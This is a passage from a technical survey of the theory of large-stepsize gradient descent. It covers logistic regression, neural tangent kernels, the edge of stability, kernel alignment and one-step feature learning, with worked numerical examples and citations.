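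If L(wₜ) is at most 2/η, the bracket is not negative, so the loss does not rise at that step. The next loss is then also at most 2/η, so the loss never rises again. The theorem uses the slightly stricter threshold 1/η. Once the loss meets that threshold, the loss after t more steps is at most of order ln²(γ²ηt)/(γ²ηt).

The bound on the average loss gives a time of order η²/γ² for the loss to reach 1/η, which is too pessimistic. An example on the wrong side by a distance of order η has a loss of order η, but the slope of the loss there is only about 1, so Q is the better quantity to follow. Each step moves the weights by at least γηQ along w*, and the weights can't move further than order η/γ in total. When η is large, the sum of Q over all steps is therefore at most of order 1/γ².

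It follows that Q drops below both 1/(2η) and 1/(2n) within on the order of (η + n)/γ² steps. When Q is below 1/(2n), no example can have a slope above 1/2, so every example is classified correctly. For such examples the loss is at most twice the slope, so L ≤ 2Q ≤ 1/η. The theorem bounds the number of steps by 60/γ² times the largest of η, n and two minor terms.

Both phases appear with only two inputs, (0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, −0.5), both with label +1. Their margin along the first axis is 0.2. The table shows a run at η = 100 and compares its loss with that of a run at η = 4.

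| Step | Output on first input | Output on second input | Loss, η = 100 | Loss, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 11.0 | −3.0 | 1.52 | 0.626 |
| 2 | −8.5 | 10.8 | 4.26 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 34.0 | −9.7 | 4.84 | 0.557 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 4.8 | 0.0040 | 0.529 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 4.9 | 0.0036 | 0.504 |

At η = 100, each early step corrects the misclassified example but overshoots, and on two of these steps the overshoot pushes the other example to the wrong side. But the two inputs agree on the first coordinate, so every update increases the first weight. By step 4 that weight is about 40, enough to keep both outputs positive. The loss is then below 1/η = 0.01 and keeps falling. The theorem guarantees this only within 150,000 steps, so its constants are very loose here.

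### What the oscillation buys

A larger stepsize speeds up the stable phase but, as far as the theorem can tell, may lengthen the oscillating phase. Wu and colleagues balance the two by tying the stepsize to the number of steps T:

η = γ²T/120

If T is at least 120/γ² times the larger of n and e ≈ 2.72, the oscillating phase takes up at most half of the steps, and the final loss is at most

480 ln²(γ⁴T²) / (γ⁴T²)

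This is of order ln²(T)/T². The next table gives its values for a margin of 0.1 and up to 100 examples. For comparison, the last column gives the bound on the average loss at η = 4. That bound also applies to the final loss, because the loss never rises at that stepsize.

| Steps T | Stepsize γ²T/120 | Bound on final loss | Bound at η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 100 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 |
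| 12 million | 1,000 | 0.000018 | 0.00037 |
| 120 million | 10,000 | 0.00000026 | 0.000050 |

Two upper bounds cannot prove that oscillation is necessary, since a better analysis might improve the bound for small steps. Wu and colleagues therefore add a lower bound, using the inputs

(γ, √(1 − γ²)) and (γ, −√(1 − γ²)/2)

both with label +1 and with γ below 0.1. On these two points, any run from zero whose loss never rises has a loss of at least c/t after t steps, where c depends only on γ.

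If the loss must fall at every step, the first step rules out large stepsizes. It moves the weights to η/2 times the average input. The second input points away from that average, so the output on that input drops below −η/20 and the average loss is at least η/40. This exceeds the starting loss, ln 2, whenever η is above 40 ln 2 ≈ 28. Smaller stepsizes make progress slow, because by convexity each step lowers the loss by at most η‖∇L‖², which is at most ηL². Once the loss is small, it therefore falls no faster than about 1/(ηt). The 2024 lower bound applies only to linear predictors.

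In an experiment with 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8, larger stepsizes gave a lower loss once training had stabilised, and late in training the loss was roughly proportional to 1/(ηt). The stable phase began before the classifier had fitted every label, which suggests that the bound on the transition time depends more strongly on n than it needs to. For stochastic gradient descent with one fresh example per step, however, Wu and colleagues bound the average error rate at any large stepsize by order 1/(γ²t) and find no gain from increasing η beyond logarithmic factors. They also do not show that large steps give a better classifier. Their bound on the length of the weights grows with η, so they cannot guarantee a good margin at the end of training.

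### Why squared loss does not tolerate this

Under squared loss, the gradient grows with the error, so when the stepsize is above the stability limit, a linear model overshoots by more at each step. The slope of the logistic loss is bounded, so a step moves the weights by at most η, however wrong the predictions are. In the two-input example, the loss never exceeded 5, even though the stepsize was more than ten times the descent lemma's limit.

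Bounded steps prevent training from blowing up, but to converge, training must also reach a region flat enough for the stepsize. A linear model with squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so no such region exists for a stepsize above the limit. In a catapult, a network reaches a flatter region by shrinking its kernel. With logistic loss, the kernel can stay fixed because the loss itself flattens as the outputs grow.

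The exponential loss e^(−z), where z is the output times the label, flattens in the same way but has an unbounded slope for negative z, and gradient descent with a large constant stepsize can oscillate catastrophically. Wu and colleagues can include this loss in their analysis only after replacing the part for negative z with a straight line. Their guarantee also depends on how fast the loss flattens. If it decays like 1/z² instead of exponentially, their best guarantee improves only from order T^(−1/2) at a constant stepsize to order T^(−3/4) at a stepsize of order √T.

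### Wide networks in the fixed-kernel regime

The same split works for the two-layer ReLU network that Ji and Telgarsky studied. The reference weights again move each neuron in the direction that defines the kernel margin γ, but now by an extra distance of order η/γ. The proof must show that these directions still help after some neurons have switched on or off.

Theorem 6 of Wu and colleagues covers T steps at any stepsize η. For logistic loss, define

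R = (6/γ) ( √(1 + ln²(γ²ηT)) + C + √(2 ln(2n/δ)) + η )

where C measures how unevenly the output weights split between +1 and −1. The width must satisfy

m ≥ ( (30 R^(1/3) + 10 ln^(1/4)(n/δ)) / γ )⁶

Then, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the weights stay within distance R of their starting values for all T steps. The average loss satisfies a bound of the same form as in the linear case. The stable phase begins once the loss is below both (ln 2)/n and about 1/(22η), which takes at most on the order of max(η, n ln n)/γ² steps.

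For a large stepsize, R is about 6η/γ, and the width condition becomes roughly

m ≥ 2.6 × 10¹⁰ η²/γ⁸

The stepsize can be arbitrarily large only if one chooses the width after the stepsize. At a given width, the theorem limits the stepsize η to about γ⁴√m/160,000. With the largest possible margin, 1/2, a stepsize of 100 requires almost 7 × 10¹⁶ neurons.

The width condition keeps the network close to its linearisation. If the weights travel a total distance R, at most a fraction of order (R²/m)^(1/3) of the neurons can switch for each input. The gradient of the output therefore changes by at most order (R²/m)^(1/6), and the condition on m makes (R²/m)^(1/6) smaller than γ/30. The gap between the outputs of the network and its linearisation is small compared with the distance the weights travel, but it may not be small in absolute terms, because the outputs may change by order η.

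The steps are small when measured per neuron. The root-mean-square movement of a neuron's weights is at most R/√m, and the theorem's width condition keeps this below γ³/27,000 for every η, so the same limit holds at η = 1,000 as at η = 1. The outputs also change by at most R, far less than the order-√m size they must reach before a catapult begins to shrink the kernel.

Wu and colleagues summarise the consequences in a table. For logistic loss, with n and γ fixed, it comes to this:

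| Stepsize | Width at least of order | Oscillating phase | Loss after T steps at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln²(T) | not applicable | ln²(T)/T |
| order T | T² | at most T/2 steps | ln²(T)/T² |

The large stepsize lowers the loss faster per step, but it requires a wider network, so each step takes more computation. Ignoring logarithms, reaching a loss of ε takes order 1/ε steps at a constant stepsize and order 1/√ε at the large one, while the required width rises from a power of ln(1/ε) to order 1/ε. Total work, measured as steps times width, therefore rises from about 1/ε to about 1/ε^(3/2). The theorem shows that large steps are compatible with a nearly fixed kernel, but it guarantees a saving only in the number of steps.

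### Networks of any width

A few months later, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024) removed the width condition in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*, but made stronger assumptions about the data and the activation. They assume that a linear rule separates the inputs, and that the absolute value of the activation's slope always lies between some α > 0 and 1. Leaky versions of common activations satisfy the slope condition, but ReLU does not.

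Under these assumptions, the split reference point works far from initialization. If the activation is increasing, moving each neuron along w*, with the sign of its output weight, improves every output at a rate of at least αγ. The same direction works for any weights, so the proof does not need a fixed kernel. With a stepsize proportional to T, the loss after T steps is of order 1/T², without the logarithm in the 2024 bound. Cai and colleagues also extend the lower bound of order 1/t for runs whose loss never rises, so oscillation provably speeds up training for these networks. They find the same order of acceleration whether the output is scaled by 1/m or 1/√m.

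The restriction to linearly separable data is severe, because a linear classifier could solve the same problem. Cai and colleagues conjecture that the restriction is unnecessary, and their experiments support this. A leaky network with 20 neurons showed both phases on the four-point XOR problem, which no linear rule can solve. A network with four trainable layers also showed both phases on 6,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. On those images, a stepsize of 0.2 gave better test accuracy than 0.005, which the theory does not explain.

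### How long the oscillating phase really lasts

The guarantee of order 1/T² depends on the transition time, and Wu and colleagues already suspected that their bound was too large. For two-dimensional inputs and linear classifiers, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, proved that the time has a bound independent of η:

order n/γ + ln(1/γ)/γ²

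They also found datasets on which gradient descent takes nearly this long. The region of low loss is a wedge around w* that widens with distance. While gradient descent remains outside the wedge, it must keep jumping from one side to the other, and the jumps must lengthen as it moves along w*. Each jump multiplies the component along w* by at least 1 + γ². That component is at least ηγ/2 after one step and never exceeds order η/γ, up to logarithms. The ratio of these two bounds does not depend on η, so neither does the number of jumps.

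Crawshaw and Liu conjectured that the same holds in any dimension. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disproved this in October 2026. For a fixed number of examples and a small enough margin, the longest possible oscillating phase in d dimensions is of order

(ln η)^k, with k = min(n, d) − 2

In higher dimensions, an example can have almost no influence on the current updates while they slowly push it towards the wrong side of the decision boundary. When it becomes influential again, the oscillation restarts.

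In the same month, *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) proved an upper bound of order (ln η)^p, where p depends only on the margin and the rank of the data. With η = 1/ε, gradient descent then reaches a loss of ε in order (ln(1/ε))^p steps, far fewer than the earlier 1/√ε when ε is tiny. But for a margin of 0.1 and data of rank 114 or more, the paper's formula gives p = 228. Leaving out constants, (ln η)²²⁸ is smaller than η only when η exceeds about 10⁷³⁶, so the older linear bound is stronger at any stepsize one could use.

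For a single fixed dataset, the bound on the number of steps again stops depending on η when η is very large. In *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, Musat and Boumal (2026) proved that, for any number of classes, gradient descent reaches any target loss within 4n/γ² + 1 steps if η exceeds a threshold that depends on the target and the dataset. This doesn't contradict the result of Wen and colleagues, because their hardest dataset changes with η.

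The reason is a link to the perceptron, a 1950s classifier that corrects its weights only when it makes a mistake. As η grows, the logistic slope approaches 1 for misclassified examples and 0 for correctly classified ones. *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm* (2024) showed that the weights divided by η then follow a version of the perceptron that corrects all mistakes at once. This version finds a separating rule after finitely many steps. By then the weights have a length proportional to η, so all the outputs are large and the loss is exponentially small in η.

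Once a linear rule separates the data, scaling up the weights lowers the logistic loss as far as one likes without changing any prediction, so the claim of "any target loss" is less surprising than it sounds. Finding the rule is the difficult part, and a large constant stepsize has not helped much with that. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* that the 2024 speed-up appears only for target losses below order 1/n, which are small enough that every example is already classified correctly.

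### Stepsizes that grow as the loss falls

Zhang and colleagues let the stepsize adapt, using roughly η/L(wₜ) at step t. The steps lengthen as the ground gets flatter. This is the same as running gradient descent at a constant stepsize η on a transformed loss whose gradient has length at most 1, so the split reference point applies again. After 1/γ² steps, the average of the weights so far has a loss of at most

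exp(−γ²η/4)

For a margin of 0.1 and η = 10,000, that means a loss below 2 × 10⁻¹¹ after 100 steps. The method also works for the exponential loss and does not require fixing the number of steps in advance. A version for two-layer leaky ReLU networks, also on linearly separable data, needs 1/(αγ²) steps and bounds the loss at the best step.

They also prove that, on some datasets, any method that uses only gradients over the full dataset needs at least the smaller of (ln n)/(8 ln 2) and 1/(30γ²) steps just to classify every example correctly. The adaptive method is therefore optimal up to a constant factor when n can be exponentially large in 1/γ². For smaller datasets, the smallest achievable number of steps is unknown.

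Adaptive stepsizes don't have to make the loss oscillate. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves exponential convergence with growing stepsizes and a loss that never rises. But Zhang and colleagues show that, on a two-point dataset, their method needs at least order ln(1/ε) steps if the loss never rises. Allowing the loss to rise removes this dependence on ε.

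### When the minimum is at a finite distance

The results so far rely on a loss that keeps flattening as the weights grow. Penalising large weights stops this flattening. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) adds (μ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which creates a single finite minimum. The curvature near this minimum is fixed, and gradient descent becomes unstable there when the stepsize exceeds 2 divided by that curvature.

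Under a condition on the examples closest to the boundary, they locate the limit at order

1/(μ ln(1/μ))

The minimum lies at a distance of order ln(1/μ) from the origin, where the gradient of the penalty is of order μ ln(1/μ). The logistic gradient must balance it, so it has the same order. For correctly classified examples, the logistic gradient, loss and curvature are all of similar size, so the curvature at the minimum is also of order μ ln(1/μ). This limits the stable stepsize to order 1/(μ ln(1/μ)). With a stepsize a constant factor above this limit, gradient descent fails to converge from almost every starting point.

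Large stepsizes below the limit still speed up convergence. For a small penalty, μ at most of order 1/n², a stepsize of order 1/√μ reduces the number of steps from order (1/μ) ln(1/ε) to order (1/√μ) ln(1/ε). At μ = 0.0001, 1/μ is 10,000 and 1/√μ is 100. Nesterov's momentum, a standard way of accelerating gradient descent, achieves the same rate. For larger penalties, the guarantee is weaker, with the number of steps of order μ^(−2/3). For stepsizes between 1/√μ and the limit, Wu, Marion and Bartlett prove convergence from any starting point only in one dimension. They conjecture that gradient descent converges from most starting points in general.

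Without a penalty, the minimum is also finite if no linear rule separates the data. This is less of a concern for a very wide network, because the kernel's features can separate any labels when no two inputs are parallel. Non-separable data are common for a linear classifier, and large steps then become unreliable even below the local stability limit. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) studies whether gradient descent always converges below that limit. In two or more dimensions, it can instead settle into a stable cycle at half the limit or less, as *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design* (2026) recounts. The follow-up *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) links such failures to a few very large inputs that act as outliers, and studies whether convergence returns when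 all inputs have the same length.

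## How the kernel changes in practical networks and under large steps

In the large-step theorems for classification, the kernel stays nearly fixed because the width grows like η², so a large stepsize η requires an enormous network. Practical networks are much narrower. Researchers who recompute the kernel during training find that it changes a great deal, usually fastest in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). Large steps change it further, in ways that can help the network learn.

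### Measuring the change

To compare kernels from different moments of training, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, used a kernel distance. For two kernel matrices H and H′ on the same inputs, it is

1 − Tr(HH′) / (‖H‖ ‖H′‖)

where ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as long vectors. The earlier pair of inputs 60 degrees apart has kernel entries 1/2 and 1/6. If training reduced the 1/6 to zero, so that learning about one input no longer affected the other, the distance would be 0.05. If the entry became −1/6, the distance would be 0.2.

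The measure ignores scale, so the distance between a kernel and its double is zero. In the one-example catapult model, the kernel is a single number, so the distance would stay at zero even while the kernel fell from 3 to 0.2. The measure therefore detects changes in how examples influence one another, but not the changes in size that determine stability.

Fort and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. They tracked the kernel's velocity, the distance it moved in 0.4 epochs divided by that time. The velocity was high for two or three epochs, then dropped and settled at a low but non-zero value. Standard schedules lower the stepsize late in training, which could itself slow the kernel, so the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 run at a constant stepsize and saw the same pattern. A wide residual network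 and a simple convolutional network behaved similarly.

To test whether the kernel's early change is useful, they also trained the network normally up to some epoch, linearised it there, and trained only the linearised version from then on. Linearising at the start gives ordinary fixed-kernel training. Waiting three or four epochs cut the error by at least a factor of three, and waiting 30 to 90 epochs out of 200 essentially matched the fully trained network. A fixed kernel can therefore describe later training fairly well, but only if it is the kernel that earlier training produced.

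In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three image classifiers, LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The kernel changed rapidly for about 2,000 steps. To study the slower phase that followed, they saved the kernel at steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 and measured how far later kernels were from each saved one. The distance rose at first and then levelled off, whereas it would have kept growing if the kernel were drifting steadily in one direction.

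They call this the cone effect, because the kernels are like arrows at a similar angle to a common axis. If every arrow is 20 degrees from the axis and their sideways parts are perpendicular to one another, the distance between any two arrows is sin²(20°) ≈ 0.12, however much time separates them.

Zhou and colleagues present this as a correction to Fort and colleagues, who they say treated the later kernel as approximately fixed. But Fort and colleagues had reported that the kernel kept moving and improving, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears. The new evidence is about how the kernel moves and how useful that movement is. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the linearisation test over 10,000 steps, linearising later generally gave higher test accuracy, especially after step 2,000. They also show a counterexample in which the kernel kept evolving throughout with no clear second phase,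 and they leave open what causes the difference.

### Is width or stepsize responsible?

These results look very different from the close agreement that Lee and colleagues found between wide networks and their linearisations. Their wide residual network had 1,024 channels, while a standard ResNet-20 has at most 64. They also chose stepsizes small enough to follow gradient flow, which is not a goal of ordinary training. Either difference could explain why the kernel changes.

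Fort and colleagues separated the effect of limited width from that of large steps. At each point where they switched to linearised training, they also continued ordinary training on a second copy of the network, using the lowest stepsize that still converged in 1,000 epochs. If large steps were the only reason for the kernel to change, this copy should have done no better than the linearised one. It did clearly better when the switch came in the first few epochs, but the gap disappeared for later switches. Limited width is therefore enough to change the kernel early in training, and shrinking the stepsize does not restore the fixed-kernel regime.

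The convergence proofs use a stepsize of order λ₀/n². In a network of ordinary width, a step this small makes training follow gradient flow, but it does not keep training in the fixed-kernel regime, because gradient flow itself leaves that regime.

### Sharpness at the edge of stability

When the kernel changes, the largest stable stepsize also changes. For squared loss, the sharpness is usually close to the kernel's largest eigenvalue (divided by n if the loss is an average), so it would stay roughly constant if the kernel were fixed. Cohen and colleagues found that in full-batch training the sharpness tends to rise while it is below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening.

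One example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At η = 0.01, the stability limit is a sharpness of 2/0.01 = 200. Once the sharpness reached that value, the weights began to swing back and forth along the Hessian's top eigenvector, a little further each time, as they would on a quadratic. The swings were at first too small to affect the loss, but after about 215 steps the loss jumped.

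The loss then resumed falling, though unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. On a quadratic, training would have diverged. Cohen and colleagues saw this behavior, called the edge of stability, in eleven network designs under both squared loss and cross-entropy, and in a transformer trained on text. Momentum raises the threshold, to 3.8/η at the common setting of 0.9, and the sharpness rises to that threshold instead.

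In another run, they trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, then cut the stepsize to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began rising again and levelled off at the new threshold, so the larger stepsize had evidently been limiting it.

A VGG network trained on all of CIFAR-10 had a sharpness of 6.3 at the start, which puts the initial stability limit on the stepsize at 2/6.3 ≈ 0.32. Under gradient flow, the sharpness rose to 2,227.6, so a stepsize has to be below 0.0009 to stay stable throughout training.

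| | Stable throughout | Edge of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Stepsize | below 0.0009 | 0.16 |
| Sharpness that 2/η allows | 2,228 or more | 12.5 |
| Steps to 99% training accuracy | at least 16,622 | 329 |

The stepsize of 0.16 is only half the largest stepsize allowed at the start, so a calculation from the starting weights would classify it as safe, which is correct for the first steps. The calculation would not predict that the sharpness later rises to the limit for this stepsize, or that training still works when it does.

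A catapult differs from training at the edge of stability because its sharpness starts above the limit of 2/η and usually ends well below it. Even so, Cohen and colleagues suggest that training at the edge of stability may be an endless series of tiny catapults, each of which undoes a little of the sharpening. A theory of such training has to explain why the sharpness ends up so close to 2/η. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function with this property and proved that, from a large region of starting points, training on it converges with a sharpness just below 2/η. They note that in better-understood problems, such as matrix factorisation, the final sharpness is often further from 2/η.

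Cohen and colleagues conclude that no proof based on the descent lemma can cover the stepsizes people use on standard networks, because the sharpness does not stay below 2/η. When they chose the stepsize according to the lemma, resetting it at every step to one over the current sharpness, training was much slower than with a fixed stepsize of one over the initial sharpness.

Progressive sharpening is milder in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks, which fits the theory that the kernel of a wide enough network barely changes during training. Under cross-entropy, the sharpness drops late in training because the loss itself flattens, even though the kernel's top eigenvalue keeps rising. With random batches, the sharpness does not settle at any predictable value, though larger stepsizes still lead to flatter regions. Cohen and colleagues did not know why sharpening happens.

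### Large steps align the kernel with the labels

The stepsize also influences which patterns the kernel favours. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li measured the alignment between the kernel matrix H and the list of labels y:

yᵀHy / (‖y‖² ‖H‖)

The alignment is 1 when H is proportional to yyᵀ, so that training on one example moves the network's output on every other example towards its own label. For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, the alignment is 0.89 if their labels agree and 0.45 if they are opposite. High alignment means that the labels lie mostly along the kernel's leading eigenvectors, which gradient descent learns fastest.

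The experiments used a two-layer linear network trained on synthetic data, and a four-layer fully connected network and a small vision transformer trained on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. In all three networks, larger stepsizes produced a final kernel that was better aligned with the labels. All runs of a given network started from the same weights and stopped at roughly the same loss, so the better alignment was not simply due to reaching a lower loss.

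At the edge of stability, the sharpness repeatedly rises above 2/η and falls back, and nearly all of the improvement came while it was falling. The table adds up the intervals reported for one run of each network.

| Network | Sharpness | Steps | Total change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | falling | 12 | +0.057 |
| Fully connected | rising | 36 | −0.015 |
| Vision transformer | falling | 55 | +0.021 |
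| Vision transformer | rising | 240 | −0.010 |

They explain the pattern with the two-layer linear network. From a small start, its hidden neurons soon all respond to one common feature. The outputs on the n examples are then cv, where the number c is the size of the output layer and the vector v lists the feature's value on each example. If the rows of X are the inputs, the kernel matrix is

H = c²XXᵀ + vvᵀ

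With averaged squared loss and errors ε = cv − y, one step of gradient descent gives

c′ = c − (η/n) ε · v and v′ = v − (η/n) c XXᵀε

Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. The sharpness is approximately s = c²λ₁/n. When s exceeds 2/η, the error along the top eigenvector of XXᵀ grows until it dominates. Write e for its size. If the labels have little to do with that eigenvector, squaring the two updates gives, to leading order,

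change in c² ≈ −2ηe²/n

change in ‖v‖² ≈ (ηλ₁e²/n)(ηs − 2)

The −2 in the bracket also appears under gradient flow, and by itself it would shrink v along with c. The ηs comes from the square of the step, so it appears only with finite steps, and it exceeds 2 exactly when the sharpness is above the limit. The oscillation therefore shrinks c, which lowers the sharpness, while v grows. Before and after such an episode, v points almost exactly along y, so as vvᵀ grows relative to c²XXᵀ, the kernel's leading eigenvectors turn towards the labels. Earlier analyses of the same model had dropped the terms in η².

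If training ends at the edge of stability, c² is about 2n/(ηλ₁). Fitting the labels requires cv = y, so the weight of the label term relative to XXᵀ, ‖v‖²/c², equals ‖y‖²/c⁴, which is proportional to η². Doubling the stepsize therefore quadruples this relative weight.

The proof assumes that the neurons share exactly one feature, that a single direction oscillates, and that the loss after each episode is no higher than before it. For non-linear networks, the best evidence comes from an intervention by Jiang and colleagues on a central flow. This is a smooth curve that follows the average path of gradient descent at the edge of stability by adding a penalty on sharpness to gradient flow. At three points on the curve for the fully connected network, they removed the penalty and continued training. Each time, the alignment ended up lower than with the penalty. Because the paths differ only in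 the penalty, this is good evidence that reducing the sharpness improves the alignment.

It is less certain whether better alignment improves accuracy on new examples. Jiang and colleagues saw the test loss improve after the oscillations, and they cite a bound on test error by Arora and colleagues that shrinks as the labels align more closely with the leading eigenvectors. But that bound assumes the kernel stays at its starting value, so it is only suggestive for a kernel that training has adapted to the labels.

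### Features from a single large step

One step can be enough to teach a network features that its starting kernel lacks. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed a two-layer network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ · x)

with a smooth activation, starting weight vectors of length about 1, and output weights aᵣ of size about 1/√m. The number of examples n, the input dimension d and the width m all grow in proportion, and the inputs are Gaussian. They take one gradient step on the hidden layer and then fit the output layer by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on fresh data.

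With so few examples, ridge regression with the starting NTK, or with any of a wide class of other fixed kernels, cannot beat the best linear function of the input, however non-linear the target is.

The gradient has a simple structure. Since the starting output is close to zero, the step moves neuron r in the direction

(aᵣ/(n√m)) Σⱼ yⱼ σ′(wᵣ · xⱼ) xⱼ

If we replace the slope σ′ by its average, each neuron moves by a multiple of the same vector, b = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ, and the multiple depends on the neuron. This vector points roughly along the linear part of the target.

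What the network gains then depends on the step size. Ba and colleagues put an extra factor of √m in their update, so the actual gradient is multiplied by order √m when η is of order 1, and by order m when η is of order √m. In the smaller case, each neuron shifts by only about 1/√m. The activation is nearly linear over such a short distance, so the new features add little more than a linear function of b · x. They prove that this step improves on the random starting features but cannot beat the best linear model.

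With the larger step, each neuron's weight vector moves by an amount comparable to its own length. The features become σ(wᵣ · x + cᵣ b · x), where the number cᵣ differs between neurons, and a weighted sum of them can be nonlinear in b · x. For certain targets that depend on one direction of the input, ridge regression on these features beats the linear limit, and therefore also the NTK.

Most of the difference between a step of order m and the stepsizes in the kernel proofs again comes from the units. The small output weights make the kernel small, of order 1/m after dividing by n, so the stability limit on the stepsize is of order m. The next table compares this network with the same one in the NTK parameterisation, whose output weights are of order 1. The entries are orders of magnitude, and the last column also gives the change in the outputs.

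| Output weights | Stepsize | Shift of each neuron | Stepsize in kernel units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | √m | 1/√m | 1/√m |
| 1/√m | m | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/√m | 1 |
| 1 | √m | 1 | √m |

The second and third rows use the same stepsize relative to the stability limit, but the features change only in the second. This agrees with Atanasov and colleagues' argument that the scale of the output determines how far the weights must move. In the NTK parameterisation, moving the neurons that far in one step requires a stepsize √m times the stability limit and produces output errors of order √m, much like those at the peak of a catapult.

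Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved that such a step can reduce the number of examples needed to learn a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r directions of a d-dimensional input. Kernel methods need on the order of dᵖ examples, while a two-layer ReLU network trained with one large step needs about d²r + drᵖ. With d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, and ignoring constants, this is roughly 22,000 examples instead of 100 million.

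Their first step uses a stepsize of order √d and a weight decay that exactly cancels the starting weights, so the new hidden weights come only from the gradient. With the constant and linear parts of the labels removed, a neuron's gradient is, to leading order, proportional to Mwᵣ, where M is the target's average matrix of second derivatives. M maps every irrelevant direction to zero, so every neuron's new weights lie close to the span of the r relevant directions. A random starting vector has only a small component in those directions, so the gradient is of order 1/√d, which is why the stepsize is of order √d.

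The stepsize does not depend on the width m because the output has no factor of 1/√m and starts at exactly zero, so no neuron's gradient depends on the others. With that factor, the equivalent stepsize would be of order √(dm). The step exceeds the stability limit set by the starting kernel by a factor of order m√d, but this does no harm because the algorithm takes only one such step. The algorithm then redraws the biases and trains only the output layer, which is a convex problem, with a stepsize as small as the proof requires.

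The result requires M to be non-zero in all r relevant directions. Damian and colleagues construct polynomials that violate this condition and argue, partly heuristically, that gradient descent then needs at least about d^(p/2) examples. When the condition holds, the learned features carry over to other tasks. Retraining the output layer on a new polynomial in the same directions takes only about rᵖ examples, whatever the input dimension.

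Later work extends the idea to classification and to several large steps. A 2025 paper by Taheri and colleagues includes a theorem on the XOR distribution, where the label depends on the product of two of the d coordinates. The kernel guarantees they list for this problem require about d² steps, d² examples and a width polynomial in d. Their network has constant width m, and each neuron squares its input. With a stepsize of η = m, stochastic gradient descent classifies perfectly after log d steps, rounded up, using a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000, that is at most ten steps, compared with about a million under the kernel guarantees.

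The logarithm comes from geometric growth. While the outputs are small, each step multiplies a neuron's weights on the two relevant coordinates by a constant matrix and on average leaves the others unchanged. The relevant part starts at about 1/√d of the neuron's length, so it dominates after a number of steps proportional to log d. The squared activation suits this problem unusually well because a product of two coordinates is quadratic. For ReLU, Taheri and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Glasgow that requires both the number of steps and the width to be a power of log d.

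### Convergence for general architectures

The feature-learning theorems cover only one or a few steps, while the kernel proofs cover the whole of training. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) analyses full-batch training under squared loss without assuming that the kernel stays fixed. Its theorem requires every block of the network to equal its Taylor series near each point, which excludes ReLU. Attention, normalisation and residual connections are allowed, so the theorem covers a common type of transformer.

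The width condition is mild. One block near the output needs more than nd neurons, where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the data, and the other layers may be narrow. With 1,000 examples in 10 dimensions, one layer needs more than 10,000 neurons, whereas the proof by Du and colleagues needs a width of order n⁶.

Each step multiplies the loss by at most

1 − η (1 − ηβ/2) (2μₜ/n)

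where β bounds the curvature along the path and μₜ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at step t. The kernel proofs have a similar factor, and they use the fixed kernel to keep the eigenvalue above λ₀/2 throughout. Wang shows only that μₜ is positive at every step, for almost every starting point. It may still shrink towards zero. If successive factors were 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, the loss would fall at every step and never get below half its starting value.

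The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, a region where the gradient is smaller than some tolerance. The network may fit the data badly there. Wang also proves that the network fits the data perfectly at every exact stationary point outside a set of measure zero, but gradient descent may approach a point inside that set.

Wang describes the allowed stepsizes as much larger than those of kernel proofs, because they do not depend on the largest width. Under a standard random initialisation (Xavier), the bound depends on the depth D and a bottleneck dimension r. Each weight matrix has a smaller dimension, and r is the largest of these. A wide layer therefore raises r only when an adjacent layer is also wide.

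Part of this advantage again comes from the choice of units. In a two-layer network with one output, Xavier initialisation gives the output weights a variance of about 2/m. The kernel then stays of order one as the network gets wider, so the stability limit does not shrink with width either. The allowed stepsize could also be tiny in absolute terms, since it scales as an unspecified power of 1/√(rD). With r = 100 and D = 100, a fourth power would give about 10⁻⁸.

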